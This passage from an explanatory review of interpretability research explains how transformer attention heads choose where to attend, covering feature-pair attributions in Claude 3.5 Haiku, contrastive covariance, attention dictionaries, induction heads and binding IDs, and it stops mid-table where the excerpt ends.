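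The same heads play similar roles in arithmetic. Haiku accepts 18+5=23 and rejects 18+6=23. In both texts, these heads attend from "23" to the second number. The concordance heads do so more strongly when the sum is right, and the discordance heads when it is wrong. The feature at "23" was for numbers separated by an interval of 5. Its interaction with "5" raised the attention score in the concordance heads and lowered it in the discordance heads, and its interaction with "6" did the opposite. The researchers saw no clear sign that the model had worked out the sum first.

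Whether a sum is correct depends on three numbers, as with the matching triples, so one of the two tokens must already carry information about the third number. The interval feature would provide that information. The number 23 has no special connection with 5 until an 18 appears before the 23, so earlier layers have presumably compared 18 with 23 and written the result at "23".

The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$, which depend on neither the feature dictionary nor the chosen texts, were mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads. If $v$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, its score against a copy of itself has the sign of $\lambda$. Concordance heads therefore tend to attend where query and key match, much like the copy-checking heads of the toy models, and discordance heads tend to attend where they clash. This suggests that the heads make a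 general comparison that applies to many subjects, although Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary and don't know which properties the heads can check.

They also cite work that found "consistency heads" in the early and middle layers of open models by measuring the importance of connections between components. That work supports the role of these heads in models other than Haiku, but it doesn't support the particular feature pairs.

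### How much of this the tokens supply

Whether these cases support the narrow view, on which a token's identity is enough, depends on where each feature comes from. The labels give a rough indication:

| Attention | Feature at the query | Feature at the key |
|---|---|---|
| From "Sally" to "Aunt" | "First name": token | "Title preceding name": token |
| From "Mary" to "Sue" | "Mary": token | "Token after 'Mary'": context |
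| From the quotation mark to "petit" | "Opposite": context | "Adjective": token |
| From the bracket to the tokens of option B | "About to answer": context | "Correct answer": context |
| From "yellow" to "banana" | "Yellow": token | "Banana": token |
| From "23" to "5" | "Interval of 5": context | "5": token |

Features at the two positions help explain the attention in all six rows, but the tokens alone could have supplied both features in only two of them. In the other four, changing the text elsewhere could remove one of the features without changing either token. The six cases are not a representative sample, because the researchers chose texts in which attention was likely to be interesting.

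### What steering can establish

A successful steering experiment shows that the model uses a feature to direct attention on that text. It doesn't prove the whole explanation, partly because steering changes only one side of a feature pair. Removing the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" removes its interactions with every feature at the query and with the query-side bias, so the attributions are still needed to determine which interaction mattered most.

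Steering the query can change the score of every key, because all keys are scored against the same query. If attention to "banana" falls, the score for "banana" may have dropped or another token's score may have risen, and the attention weights alone don't show which.

An SAE's feature activations can't normally go below zero, but the researchers also steered them to negative values in several experiments. Setting a feature that favours a token to zero stops it from adding to the token's score, while a negative value makes it subtract from that score, possibly by enough to outweigh other features that would have kept the attention in place. A result that appears only with strong negative steering is therefore weak evidence of how much the feature contributes in ordinary use.

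The result also doesn't show that the pair is sufficient. Adding the "correct answer" feature to a wrong option changed the answer, but the text was already a multiple-choice question, with lettered options and the model about to pick one. The experiment did not vary this context, and the same feature might do nothing without it.

An explanation that is correct for one text can also fail on another. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Haiku that attends from the last three digits of a year to the "1" before them. Attributions on individual years paired a feature for the three digits with a feature for the token "1", which suggested that the head would respond to every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tried the years one by one in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly to the "1" only for years up to 1986. Neither the attributions nor the attention patterns had shown this limit.

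Kamath and colleagues also name each head after what it does in the text being studied, and they don't expect it to do only that elsewhere. The head that selects multiple-choice answers, for example, had a broader function on ordinary text. They describe their method as "somewhat brute force" and the cases as first attempts.

### Other models and newer tools

All these feature pairs come from one 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Luger and colleagues used it again in their May 2026 follow-up, though they also released part of their software and a demonstration on Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google.

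For a long time, the main open tools could not repeat the analysis. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a library that draws attribution graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters. It freezes attention patterns, and they acknowledge that its graphs often miss features relevant to attention. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also used the library with attention patterns frozen. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to an image-generation model, likewise treats attention as constant and leaves its causes to future work.

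In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced an open alternative in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. The website Neuronpedia can draw graphs that include attention for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, using a method built by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. For each attention feature in a graph, the site lists the query and key features that contributed most to where it attends.

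These graphs use Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents as a replacement for a model's attention layers. Lorsa learns its own QK circuits, so an explanation of where a Lorsa feature attends applies to the original model's heads only as far as the two work alike. Researchers can use the tool to try Anthropic's cases on another model, but its release is not a replication.

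*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) contains the closest parallel to one of the cases, a feature-level account of why GPT-2's heads attend as they do in a text about the opposite of "large". The model was first trained further so that each head attended to fewer tokens. On average, 90% of the total attribution then came from 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary model. This makes an explanation much easier to read, but the explanation applies to a modified GPT-2. The ordinary one spreads the computation across more heads, as Haiku seems to do when it copies a name.

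Other researchers have explained attention without SAE features. Lee and colleagues applied their contrastive method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) keep the query whole and split the key into the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs. They rank these components by how much their contributions to the attention scores vary from key to key, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output.

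The method was tested on 100 prompts like the one in which John gives Mary a drink. In GPT-2 small, the name that the model should predict received the most credit on 97% of them. The second mention of the other name lost the credit it would otherwise have had for promoting itself, while the first mention kept it. The pattern disappeared in control texts with three different names and recurred in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The test covers more texts and models than Anthropic's cases, but all the prompts are of one type. The method identifies which earlier component raised a score, but not which property of the text that component had detected.

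## How much feature explanations leave out

Kamath and colleagues chose texts where attention was likely to be interesting, so their successes don't show how much feature pairs explain in general. Measuring that requires keeping only the features an explanation names and checking how much of the attention they reproduce. Several groups have tried this since 2024, but their figures are hard to compare because some groups measure how much attention changes when they alter a feature, while others measure the error in a reconstructed attention pattern.

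### A test on heads with known features

Lee and colleagues began with the small heads they had trained to find an item by two hidden properties. The input is 16 items and a selector. Each item is a vector with 32 entries that combines the two properties with one of ten labels, the payload. The selector has the same two properties as one of the items but no label. The head must attend from the selector to that item and output its label.

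$$x_i = A_1 z_{1,i} + A_2 z_{2,i} + A_y e_{y_i} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_q = B_1 z_{1,i^*} + B_2 z_{2,i^*} + \text{noise}$$

Here $i^*$ is the matching item, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are lists of $r_1$ and $r_2$ signs (each +1 or −1), $e_{y_i}$ selects the label, and the $A$ and $B$ matrices are random and fixed. The items and the selector store the same property in different directions, so the head must learn which directions correspond. A second version of the task uses continuous values instead of signs. The 16-dimensional heads reached 99% accuracy on both versions, while the 8-dimensional heads reached 99% with signs but only about 85% with continuous values.

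The method, contrastive covariance, finds the part of a head that compares one chosen property. For the first property, and with $\mathbf{q}$ and $\mathbf{k}$ for the query and key vectors, it works like this:

1. Take a query and two keys. One key has the same first property as the query, and the other has a different one. Both keys have the same second property, picked at random.
2. For each key, multiply every entry of the query by every entry of the key. This gives a table $\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}^\top$ with $d_{\text{head}}$ rows and columns.
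3. Average the tables over many such triples, separately for matching and non-matching keys, and subtract the second average from the first. Anything that the second property contributes is in both averages and cancels.
4. Take the SVD of the difference. The number of singular values needed to reach 99% of the sum of their squares is the number of dimensions the head uses for the property. Their singular vectors give the directions, one set for queries and one for keys.

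Suppose a head has two dimensions, the first for colour and the second for size, and every query and key entry is +1 or −1. Multiplying each query entry by each key entry gives a two-by-two table of products. The product of the two colour entries is 1 when the colours match and −1 when they differ. The other three products have the same average in both cases. Subtracting the average table for differing colours from the average table for matching colours therefore leaves a 2 in one corner and zeros elsewhere. The resulting table has one non-zero singular value, so colour takes up one dimension.

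In the trained heads, the method recovered the true values of $r_1$ and $r_2$ when the two properties fit into the head together. When they didn't fit and the head stored them in superposition, the method recovered the wrong values.

Lee and colleagues then checked the directions by swapping. They took the keys of two items and exchanged only the parts lying in the recovered directions:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{k}}_a = \mathbf{k}_a + P(\mathbf{k}_b - \mathbf{k}_a), \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{k}}_b = \mathbf{k}_b + P(\mathbf{k}_a - \mathbf{k}_b)$$

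$P$ projects a vector onto those directions. The two scores swap completely only if the rest of the two keys contributes nothing to the difference between them, so the swap measures how much of that difference the directions account for. In a test on 51,200 samples, swapping both properties moved all the attention from the correct item to the other one. Swapping random directions moved much less attention, but this control is weak when the properties span nearly all of the head's dimensions, because almost any swap of that size then exchanges almost the whole key.

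### The same test on Llama

The swap was less complete in Llama 3.1-8B. Lee and colleagues first looked at filter heads, which attend to the items in a list that belong to a category named later in the text. They built 2,000 prompts and selected the three heads that most favoured the correct items. For each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries), the contrast between items inside and outside the category had a rank of 1. Each category therefore behaves like an ideal feature pair, with one direction at the query and one at the key.

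On 1,000 new prompts, swapping the five category directions between an item of the right category and one of another category moved far more attention than swapping five random directions, but not all of it. Other directions in these heads' 128 dimensions must therefore also help to separate the items.

The second test used prompts that put nine objects into nine lettered boxes, then asked which box held, for example, the jam. Nine heads attended to the right box at least 30% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The researchers looked for two features suggested by earlier work on how models link objects to places. One was the order in which each object and its box appeared, which took two or three dimensions. The other was the object's identity, which took nine or ten.

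Swapping either feature alone moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Random directions had almost no effect. The order directions also worked for questions about objects that Lee and colleagues had not used to find them, so the directions weren't tied to particular words. Lee and colleagues also ran these interventions on Qwen 3-4B.

Since the score is linear in the query, the query can be split into a part in the order directions, a part in the object directions and a remainder, and each part gives its own share of every score:

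$$s_{qk} = \frac{\mathbf{q}_{\text{order}}^\top \mathbf{k} + \mathbf{q}_{\text{object}}^\top \mathbf{k} + \mathbf{q}_{\text{rest}}^\top \mathbf{k}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Lee and colleagues show this split token by token for one prompt. The two features left part of the score unexplained, and the object's identity seemed to contribute more than the order, possibly just because it has more dimensions. The split also revealed mistakes that the softmax can hide: the order part added some score to one wrong box, and the object part to another. But the paper gives no average over prompts or heads, so it doesn't show what percentage of the score the two features explain in general.

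Such a percentage could be misleading anyway, because a remainder that is the same for every key has no effect on attention. The swap avoids this problem because it depends only on the difference between two keys. The two features also overlap somewhat, and the method assigns any overlap to whichever feature it removes first. The remainder may also contain interpretable features that nobody looked for, since contrastive covariance can only find properties that a researcher has already named.

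### Learning the pairs from attention patterns

Wynroe and Sharkey learned features from three of GPT-2 small's twelve layers by training two dictionaries of 2,400 features for each layer. One dictionary rebuilt the queries of all twelve heads from the residual stream, and the other rebuilt the keys. Unlike an SAE, these dictionaries only had to reproduce the attention patterns. The main training penalty was the KL divergence between the rebuilt and real patterns, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Two other penalties combined rebuilt keys with real queries and rebuilt queries with real keys.

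The dictionary doesn't need to record differences in score that don't affect attention. For example, if the highest score is 5, the head gives almost no attention to keys that score −20 or −30, so the dictionary can leave out the difference between them.

The dictionaries list features but not which pairs of them matter. Multiplying the two dictionaries gives a table $M$ with about 69 million entries, one for each combination of query feature, key feature and head. Wynroe and Sharkey give two reasons not to trust the largest entries. The table doesn't account for how strongly features fire in practice. It also includes pairs that never occur together, which the model may have placed close to each other because they can't interfere.

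The informal *Attention Feature Tables in Gemma 2 Residual Streams* reports that in one head, a single query feature for numerical lists takes part in 14 of the 31 largest raw entries. The author suspects that features recur like this because the normalization step's gains enlarge them.

So Wynroe and Sharkey trained a mask over the table. With $a_q$ and $a_k$ for the feature activations at the two positions, and leaving out a bias term, the score is

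$$s_{qk} = a_q^\top \left(M \odot \text{mask}\right) a_k$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. Training again compared the resulting attention pattern with the real one, and it penalized every entry that the mask let through. The mask removed more than 99.9% of the entries and left between 25,000 and 51,000 per layer, or roughly 2,100 to 4,250 per head.

That percentage flatters the method, as a footnote in the post concedes, because most of the features had died in training and masking a dead feature costs nothing:

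| Layer (from 0) | Live query features | Live key features |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 |
| 6 | 157 | 256 |
| 10 | 270 | 466 |

The mask removed 80 to 90% of the pairs among live features. Each dictionary had 14 to 20 features active at a time, so one query and one key could form 196 to 400 pairs. If the mask removed the same share of these, about 20 to 80 pairs would still contribute to a typical attention score. The number may be higher, because the mask probably keeps more pairs for features that fire often.

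Wynroe and Sharkey replaced GPT-2's attention patterns with the rebuilt ones, and the model kept almost all of the performance it loses when the patterns are removed. This result is encouraging, but the baseline is lenient because removing attention patterns hurts the model less than removing other parts. The rebuilt patterns were slightly inaccurate where attention was more spread out.

A fairly small set of feature pairs can reproduce the attention of these layers, but people can interpret only some of those pairs. In two heads already known for attending to names, the most active pair was about names, and a second query feature fired on titles that should come before a name. One randomly sampled pair linked months to numbers that might be the day. Most of the sampled pairs seemed to make sense, but the researchers called many features and pairs "extremely opaque".

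### One partner for each feature

In April 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues described a stricter approach, called QK diagonalization, in *Progress on Attention*. It also learns one set of features for queries and another for keys, but each query feature may interact only with the key feature of the same number, so the explanation of a score is a short list instead of a table.

The SVD of $W_{QK}$ already gives such a list, with one term for each dimension of the head. A learned version is useful only if far fewer terms than that are active at once. Jermyn and colleagues aimed for this along with a normalized error of about 0.25 or less, which on the usual definition means leaving at most a quarter of the variation in the pattern unexplained. They had trouble finding any setup with both few active terms and an error that low.

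About 1,000 features, all of them induction features, accounted for nearly all of the effect, regardless of the total number of features. Many were more complex than plain repetition. One applied to surnames, and another to syllables inside words that start with C or K. In some versions, half of the remaining features raised scores and half lowered them, so their effects cancelled.

Jermyn and colleagues saw two possible causes. Their training setup might be poor, or a reasonable number of one-to-one pairs might be unable to produce the patterns of real heads. They thought the second was more likely and moved on to features with several dimensions on each side. They asked readers to treat the whole update like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

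The results of the two dictionary projects would be consistent if heads use fairly few features but combine them in many ways, which a table can represent but a list of partners can't. This is only a guess, because the projects' models and error measures differ so much. The singular-vector results from Pythia and GPT-2 don't contradict it. Franco and colleagues predict a short list of singular terms only when a head attends because of a limited set of features, and they don't predict how often that happens in ordinary text.

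### Whether the head is the right unit

All these methods explain the scores of individual heads. If a model spreads one behaviour over several heads, each head's list of features could be accurate and still look disjointed.

Jermyn and colleagues tested for this with multi-token transcoders, which imitate a whole attention layer. An encoder finds features at the earlier tokens. Each feature then moves to later tokens through its own attention pattern, a fixed mixture of the patterns of the layer's real heads, and a decoder writes the result into the later token's residual stream. The transcoder can show whether features use one head or a mixture, but it can't explain where heads attend because it takes its patterns from the original model.

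The team trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, then trained others in which each feature could use only one head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. This is expected if many behaviours use several heads, because a behaviour that needs three heads in fixed proportions takes three single-head features but only one feature that can combine heads.

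The direction of the result is expected, because a mixture can always imitate one head and so should never do worse if training goes well. Only the size of the gap is informative. Features tied to one head also attended much more often between tokens with no apparent connection, an observation that doesn't depend on counting. Jermyn and colleagues described the comparison as a moderate update towards attention superposition.

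Even a single layer may be too small a unit of analysis. Heads copy value vectors from the tokens they attend to. One SAE trained jointly on these vectors from the heads in layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs, one per layer, at the same error.

The transcoder work also provides some evidence of a problem with explanations built on ordinary SAE features. When the team treated an SAE's features as what heads move and assigned each feature to a single head, many features attended very broadly or mixed unrelated behaviours. Except when very few features were active, the SAE features' error was comparable to or much worse than that of single-head features trained to take attention into account. This comparison concerns what heads copy, so it is only indirect evidence about attention scores.

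A year later, on 4 May 2026, Luger and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, wrote that they suspected some behaviours were spread over several heads but had no confirmed case in a real language model. The next day, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) described behaviours spread over the heads of a small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

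Their method leaves activations alone and splits the weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces and trains them so that few are necessary on any given text and the rest can be removed in any combination. The QK circuit of head $h$ becomes a sum over pairs, with one piece $c$ from the query weights and one piece $c'$ from the key weights:

$$W_{QK}^h = \sum_{c,\,c'} v_c \left( u_c^h \cdot u_{c'}^h \right) v_{c'}^\top$$

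Each $v$ is a direction that a piece reads from the residual stream, and each $u^h$ is what the piece writes into the queries or keys of head $h$. The formula leaves out position. In the second layer, 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces were in use, so 720 pairs describe all six heads.

No query or key piece in that layer belonged to one head alone. One query piece, active on nearly every token, produced much of the attention to recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed it, that attention dropped sharply in every head that showed it, including the one researchers would normally call the previous-token head. Other pieces were more concentrated. A query piece for verbs such as "is" and "seems" was mostly in one head, with a smaller share in a second and very little elsewhere.

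Luger and colleagues hoped to find a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only in several together. Bushnaq and colleagues' finding may not be such an example, because attention to the previous token is easy to see in one head. Bushnaq and colleagues also avoid calling their finding superposition, a term they reserve for layers that fit in more computations than they have heads.

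A list of active features can also mislead because a feature can be active without affecting the model's output. The piece for "is" and "seems" responded strongly to most such verbs, but it usually affected the output only after words like "it" or "there", when a matching key was available. After "she" or "they", it was just as active but mostly made no difference.

The decomposition predicts text less accurately than the original model, whose average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) was 2.71. With all the decomposition's pieces, the error was 2.72. With only the pieces that the method selected as important for each text, it rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached 8 to 12% of the way through its training. These figures cover the whole model, including the MLPs, so they don't measure how much the account of attention alone misses.

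### Three behaviours in one head

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis to show what a head does across many texts instead of one. They applied it to a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had studied on a narrow task. The head helps the model track the length of the current line by attending from one line break to the previous one.

On ordinary text, the head also attended from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from the end of a year to the "1" in front. To check that these behaviours were also distinct inside the head, Luger and colleagues took the token pairs where it had the largest output and plotted the main directions of variation in its queries, keys and outputs. The behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots, and together they covered most of the examples the researchers looked at.

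A component that does several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Researchers know this mostly from MLP neurons, where it implies superposition because each neuron writes in a single direction, and later layers need the output of other neurons to distinguish its meanings. An attention head can write in many directions, so it can put information about years in one and line breaks in another, and later layers can distinguish the two from the head's output alone. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether this head also takes part in superposition.

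Polysemantic heads are consistent with the idea that heads attend by feature pairs. The head's table of pairs would have three blocks with little in common. But anyone who studies a head on only one kind of text and treats the result as a full description can miss what the head does on other text.

### From explaining an example to predicting one

The year behaviour stops after 1986, so the rule that every three-digit ending attends to its "1" fails for the 13 years from 1987 to 1999. The rule came from generalizing attributions on several individual years. Those attributions were correct, but each one covers a single entry of the head's table and gives no information about the entries for other endings.

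Looking at more examples in HeadVis may not help, because it sorts them by how strongly the head attends. Users mostly see places where the head attended, and seldom see places where they would have expected it to attend but it didn't.

An attribution also starts from activations that the model has already computed. For a new text, someone could run the model up to the head in question, look up the active features and add up each pair's contribution, but by then the model can compute the attention score directly. People want an explanation to be a rule short enough to apply without running the model. Such a rule has to leave out most of the table of feature pairs, and its accuracy depends on whether the omitted entries follow the same pattern as the ones people checked.

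The explanation of a second head was instead too narrow. Kamath and colleagues had found the head on the multiple-choice question, where it picked out the correct option. Luger and colleagues looked at the texts on which it was most active, and none was a multiple-choice question. The head also worked, for instance, on a text that asks for the sentiment of a passage and on a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, features at the key marked some content as relevant, features at the query indicated that the model was about to produce matching content, and the OV circuit copied the marked content.

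The active features were different each time. The query feature for multiple choice never occurred together with the key feature for sentiment, so a list of feature pairs from multiple-choice texts would not include sentiment. Someone who took that list as complete would wrongly predict that the head does not respond to sentiment texts.

Luger and colleagues looked for a connection in the weights by passing the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and checking which other features came out close to it. The nearest ones also stood for relevant content, although they were almost perpendicular to the first in the residual stream. On this evidence, the head treats many separate features as versions of one thing. When they ran the same check on the line-width head, starting from a year feature, they found only other year features.

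Their best guess is that the second head has one general behaviour, though they aren't fully convinced. Its queries, keys and outputs formed a single cloud, while the first head's formed clusters. A single cloud could come from one broad behaviour or from many behaviours that vary along directions the plot doesn't show.

If the head does have one behaviour, it may be high-rank, meaning that the head compares queries and keys along many directions at once, none of which has a clear meaning alone. The object feature in Llama's box task is a milder case, with nine or ten dimensions. Luger and colleagues doubt that sums of rank-1 heads can approximate every real head well, which is consistent with the problems QK diagonalization had. They think most attention features might need only two to six dimensions, and some might need nearly as many as the head has. A table of feature pairs is still correct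 for such a head, but it lists many special cases of a comparison that nobody has yet described.

Luger and colleagues want a text description of this head that is precise enough to test against every example in a dataset, by eye or with a language model as grader. So far they have only a handful of examples that all fit the same loose template. A full description would also have to cover how earlier layers mark content as relevant.

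## Features that earlier layers write from the surrounding text

One of the simplest features an earlier layer can write at a token is the identity of the token before it. Induction heads use this to attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. They work only because an earlier head has added this information to the keys, which makes them the standard example of K-composition.

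### How an induction head finds its token

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two heads in different layers. Suppose each word in the text "The cat sat. The dog ran. The cat" is one token.

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information forward. It writes a "comes after 'cat'" feature at "sat" and a "comes after 'dog'" feature at "ran".
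2. In the later layer, the induction head computes a query from the final "cat". Its QK circuit gives a high score to any key whose "comes after" feature matches the query token, so it attends to "sat".
3. The induction head's OV circuit raises the logit of the attended token, and the model predicts "sat".

The same steps in algebra show where the third token enters. Write $E_k$ for the embedding of the token at position $k$ and $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ for the OV matrix of the previous-token head. Leaving out position, normalization and whatever the earlier head adds at the query,

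$$x_k = E_k + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} E_{k-1}, \qquad s_{qk} = \frac{E_q^\top W_{QK}\, E_k \;+\; E_q^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, E_{k-1}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The first term compares the tokens at the two positions. The second, which an induction head relies on, compares the query token with the token before the key.

If we swap "cat" and "dog" in the first two sentences, the text becomes "The dog sat. The cat ran. The cat", and the head should attend to "ran" instead. The query token is still "cat", and "sat" and "ran" are in the same positions as before. No table of fixed scores for pairs of vocabulary entries can describe this head, because the score for "cat" and "sat" would have to differ between the two texts.

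Olsson and colleagues' definition of an induction head supports the same point more strongly. They show a model the same sequence of random tokens twice. A head qualifies if it attends from each repeated token to the token that followed it the first time, and raises the logit of that token. The model can't have learned these pairings in training, because the sequence is random.

A head in a one-layer model can't do this, because its scores depend only on the two tokens and their positions. Olsson and colleagues tested whether that was the missing ingredient by building it into the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes a token's key with the key of the token before it:

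$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. A rough gauge of how well a model uses earlier text is how much better it predicts the 500th token than the 50th. Ordinary one-layer models predict the 500th only slightly better. One-layer models with smeared keys did develop the ability to use earlier text, and deeper models with smeared keys developed it earlier in training. The keys needed to contain information about the neighbouring token, whether an earlier head or the architecture put it there.

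In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of this gain. For large models, the evidence that induction heads are the main source of the gain is mostly correlational.

### Matches that aren't exact

Luger and colleagues found induction heads throughout Claude 3.5 Haiku. Those in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely. Some match a word with its translation or antonym. One kind matches the first items of two lists, and another matches "aunt" with "uncle".

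The head that matches "gleam" with "dream" also does ordinary induction, for example when "I'm" occurs twice. When it matches a rhyme, it attends to a line break. A line break has no sound, so earlier layers must have written the sound feature there based on the preceding line.

In an earlier example, Olsson and colleagues gave a 13-billion-parameter model lines that each followed one of four templates, such as a month and then an animal. Each line ended with a colon and a number for its template. At the colon after "January bird", one induction head attended mainly to the "April fish" line. It largely ignored "grey bird", which shares a word but follows a different template. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of the head's attention from the colons went to the correct positions. The query token is always a colon, so the head can't identify the template from that token alone.

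The same head can copy random tokens and also match templates. Olsson and colleagues suggest that it may copy literally when it works directly from the token embeddings, and match more abstractly when earlier layers have written more abstract features. The head's matrix would be the same in both cases. They had no proof of this, but it fits the later finding that looser matching appears deeper in the network, where more layers have already written to the residual stream.

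### A head that avoids matches

Another head, in a middle layer of Haiku, attends mostly between places, people and teams. In one text, it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known as a Net. In texts that Luger and colleagues then wrote themselves, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, who had played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to Zambia, the only non-European country in the list.

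To test this pattern, Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with about 20% expected by chance. They call this behaviour same-set suppression.

They found the reason in the head's queries and keys. For each country, they computed a query from "The country" followed by its name. For each city, they computed a key from a short sentence saying the city is well known. They subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key, then measured the cosine similarity between queries and keys, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

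| Vectors compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
| A country's query and other cities' keys | +0.01 |
| A country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |

A country and its cities have slightly similar representations in the residual stream, and the head's query and key weights reverse that similarity. This lowers the attention scores of cities in the country and leaves the scores of foreign cities roughly unchanged. The foreign city gets more attention because the cities in the country have lower scores.

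This head can pick the odd one out without comparing the five cities with each other. Each score depends on the country and one city, and the researchers could measure the relation in short sentences that contained only one of the two names. So far, this supports the narrow view, on which the identities of the tokens are enough. The model may need a few layers to compute that Lyon is in France, but it can do so from the name alone.

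The head's behavior was less clear-cut on ordinary text. Some of the passages on which it was most active had nothing to do with places, and in others it attended from one place to another in the same region. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what the head does.

### Why "Ivory" attends to "a"

The clearest counterexample to the narrow view comes from the same head, which attended from "Ivory" to "a" with a weight of 0.87 in the text about a trip to Zambia. The Ivory Coast and Zambian features that contributed to this attention would make it another case of attention between things that don't belong together.

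If that is right, a query from a word related to Zambia should give the "a" little attention. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention dropped to 0.08, and with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. The "a" comes before the replaced words, so its key was the same in every version. The low values for Zambia and Lusaka are hard to explain unless that key contained something about Zambia.

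The researchers also tried the other 51 African countries. The median attention was 0.27, well above the value for Zambia but far below 0.87. Same-set suppression explains why Zambia scored so low, but something more specific must explain why Ivory Coast scored so high. The Ivory Coast feature is slightly odd, since the model hasn't reached "Coast" when it processes "Ivory". The passage about Africa may have helped produce that feature, in which case both sides of the pair depend on context.

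The earlier head attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and wrote Zambian features at "a", which is good evidence of K-composition. But Luger and colleagues don't report removing that head to see whether the attention from "Ivory" changed.

### Tags that link one word to another

A Zambian feature refers to something outside the text, but some links exist only within it. To answer the question in "Ann has the pie. Tom has the jam. Who has the jam?", the model needs a link between "Tom" and "jam" that comes only from this text. Interpretability researchers call the problem of keeping such pairs together binding.

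Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models give both members of a pair the same tag, called a binding ID. "Ann" and "pie" might get tag 0, and "Tom" and "jam" tag 1. A tag has no meaning by itself and only separates one pair from another. Their hypothesis is that the model adds the tag to the vector for the word:

$$\text{entity } e:\; f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \text{attribute } a:\; f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

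Here $f_E(e)$ represents the person, $f_A(a)$ represents the attribute paired with them, and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the two halves of tag $k$. If this is right, someone could swap two tags without changing the words.

They tested this on LLaMA-30B with texts in which two people each live in the capital of a different country. To estimate the difference between the two tags, they subtracted the activations at the first country from those at the second and averaged over 500 samples, so that the countries cancelled out. They then added this difference at the first country and subtracted it at the second. In a separate test, they did the same for the people. The table gives the accuracy of the model's answers, judged against the original text.

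| Question about | No change | Countries' tags exchanged | People's tags exchanged | Both exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A model choosing at random between the two possible answers would score about 0.5, so scores near zero mean that the model consistently chose the other person's city. Swapping both sets of tags restored the original pairs, and adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

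The tags also carried over between tasks, so a tag doesn't depend much on the kind of thing it marks. In a task with three people and three countries, tags from the task itself gave an accuracy of 0.88, tags from texts about favourite foods gave 0.80, and tags from texts about coloured shapes gave 0.71. Guessing would give 0.33.

These experiments changed stored activations and measured how the answers changed, so they don't show which heads use the tags. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that some heads compare tags, because an attention score is well suited to measuring how close two tags are. The order and object directions that Lee and colleagues later found in Llama's queries and keys make this more plausible.

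Models don't use tags for every task. Feng and Steinhardt tested a multiple-choice task that lists the options before the question, using two texts that differed only in which letter labeled "Positive" and which labeled "Negative". Copying the activations from the ends of the option lines in one text into the other almost completely changed the answer, even though the tokens at those positions were identical. The model had stored each option's letter directly at the option's last tokens instead of giving the letter and option a common tag.

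### Three ways to retrieve a partner

With only two or three pairs, it is easy to mistake one kind of tag for another. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups to separate three signals that a model could use to find an answer:

- The positional signal records which group the question is about, such as the second in the list.
- The lexical signal records the word in the question. If the question is about Ann, the model looks for the item stored with "Ann".
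- The reflexive signal is a pointer to the answer itself, which an earlier step has already identified.

The reflexive signal is useful because tokens can't attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't include anything about tea, so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by looking for a name that has "tea" stored with it. But it can store a pointer to "Tim" at "tea". When "tea" appears in the question, the model can retrieve that pointer and use it to attend to "Tim".

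To tell the signals apart, the researchers ran a model on two texts and copied the last token's vector from the second run into the first.

| | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
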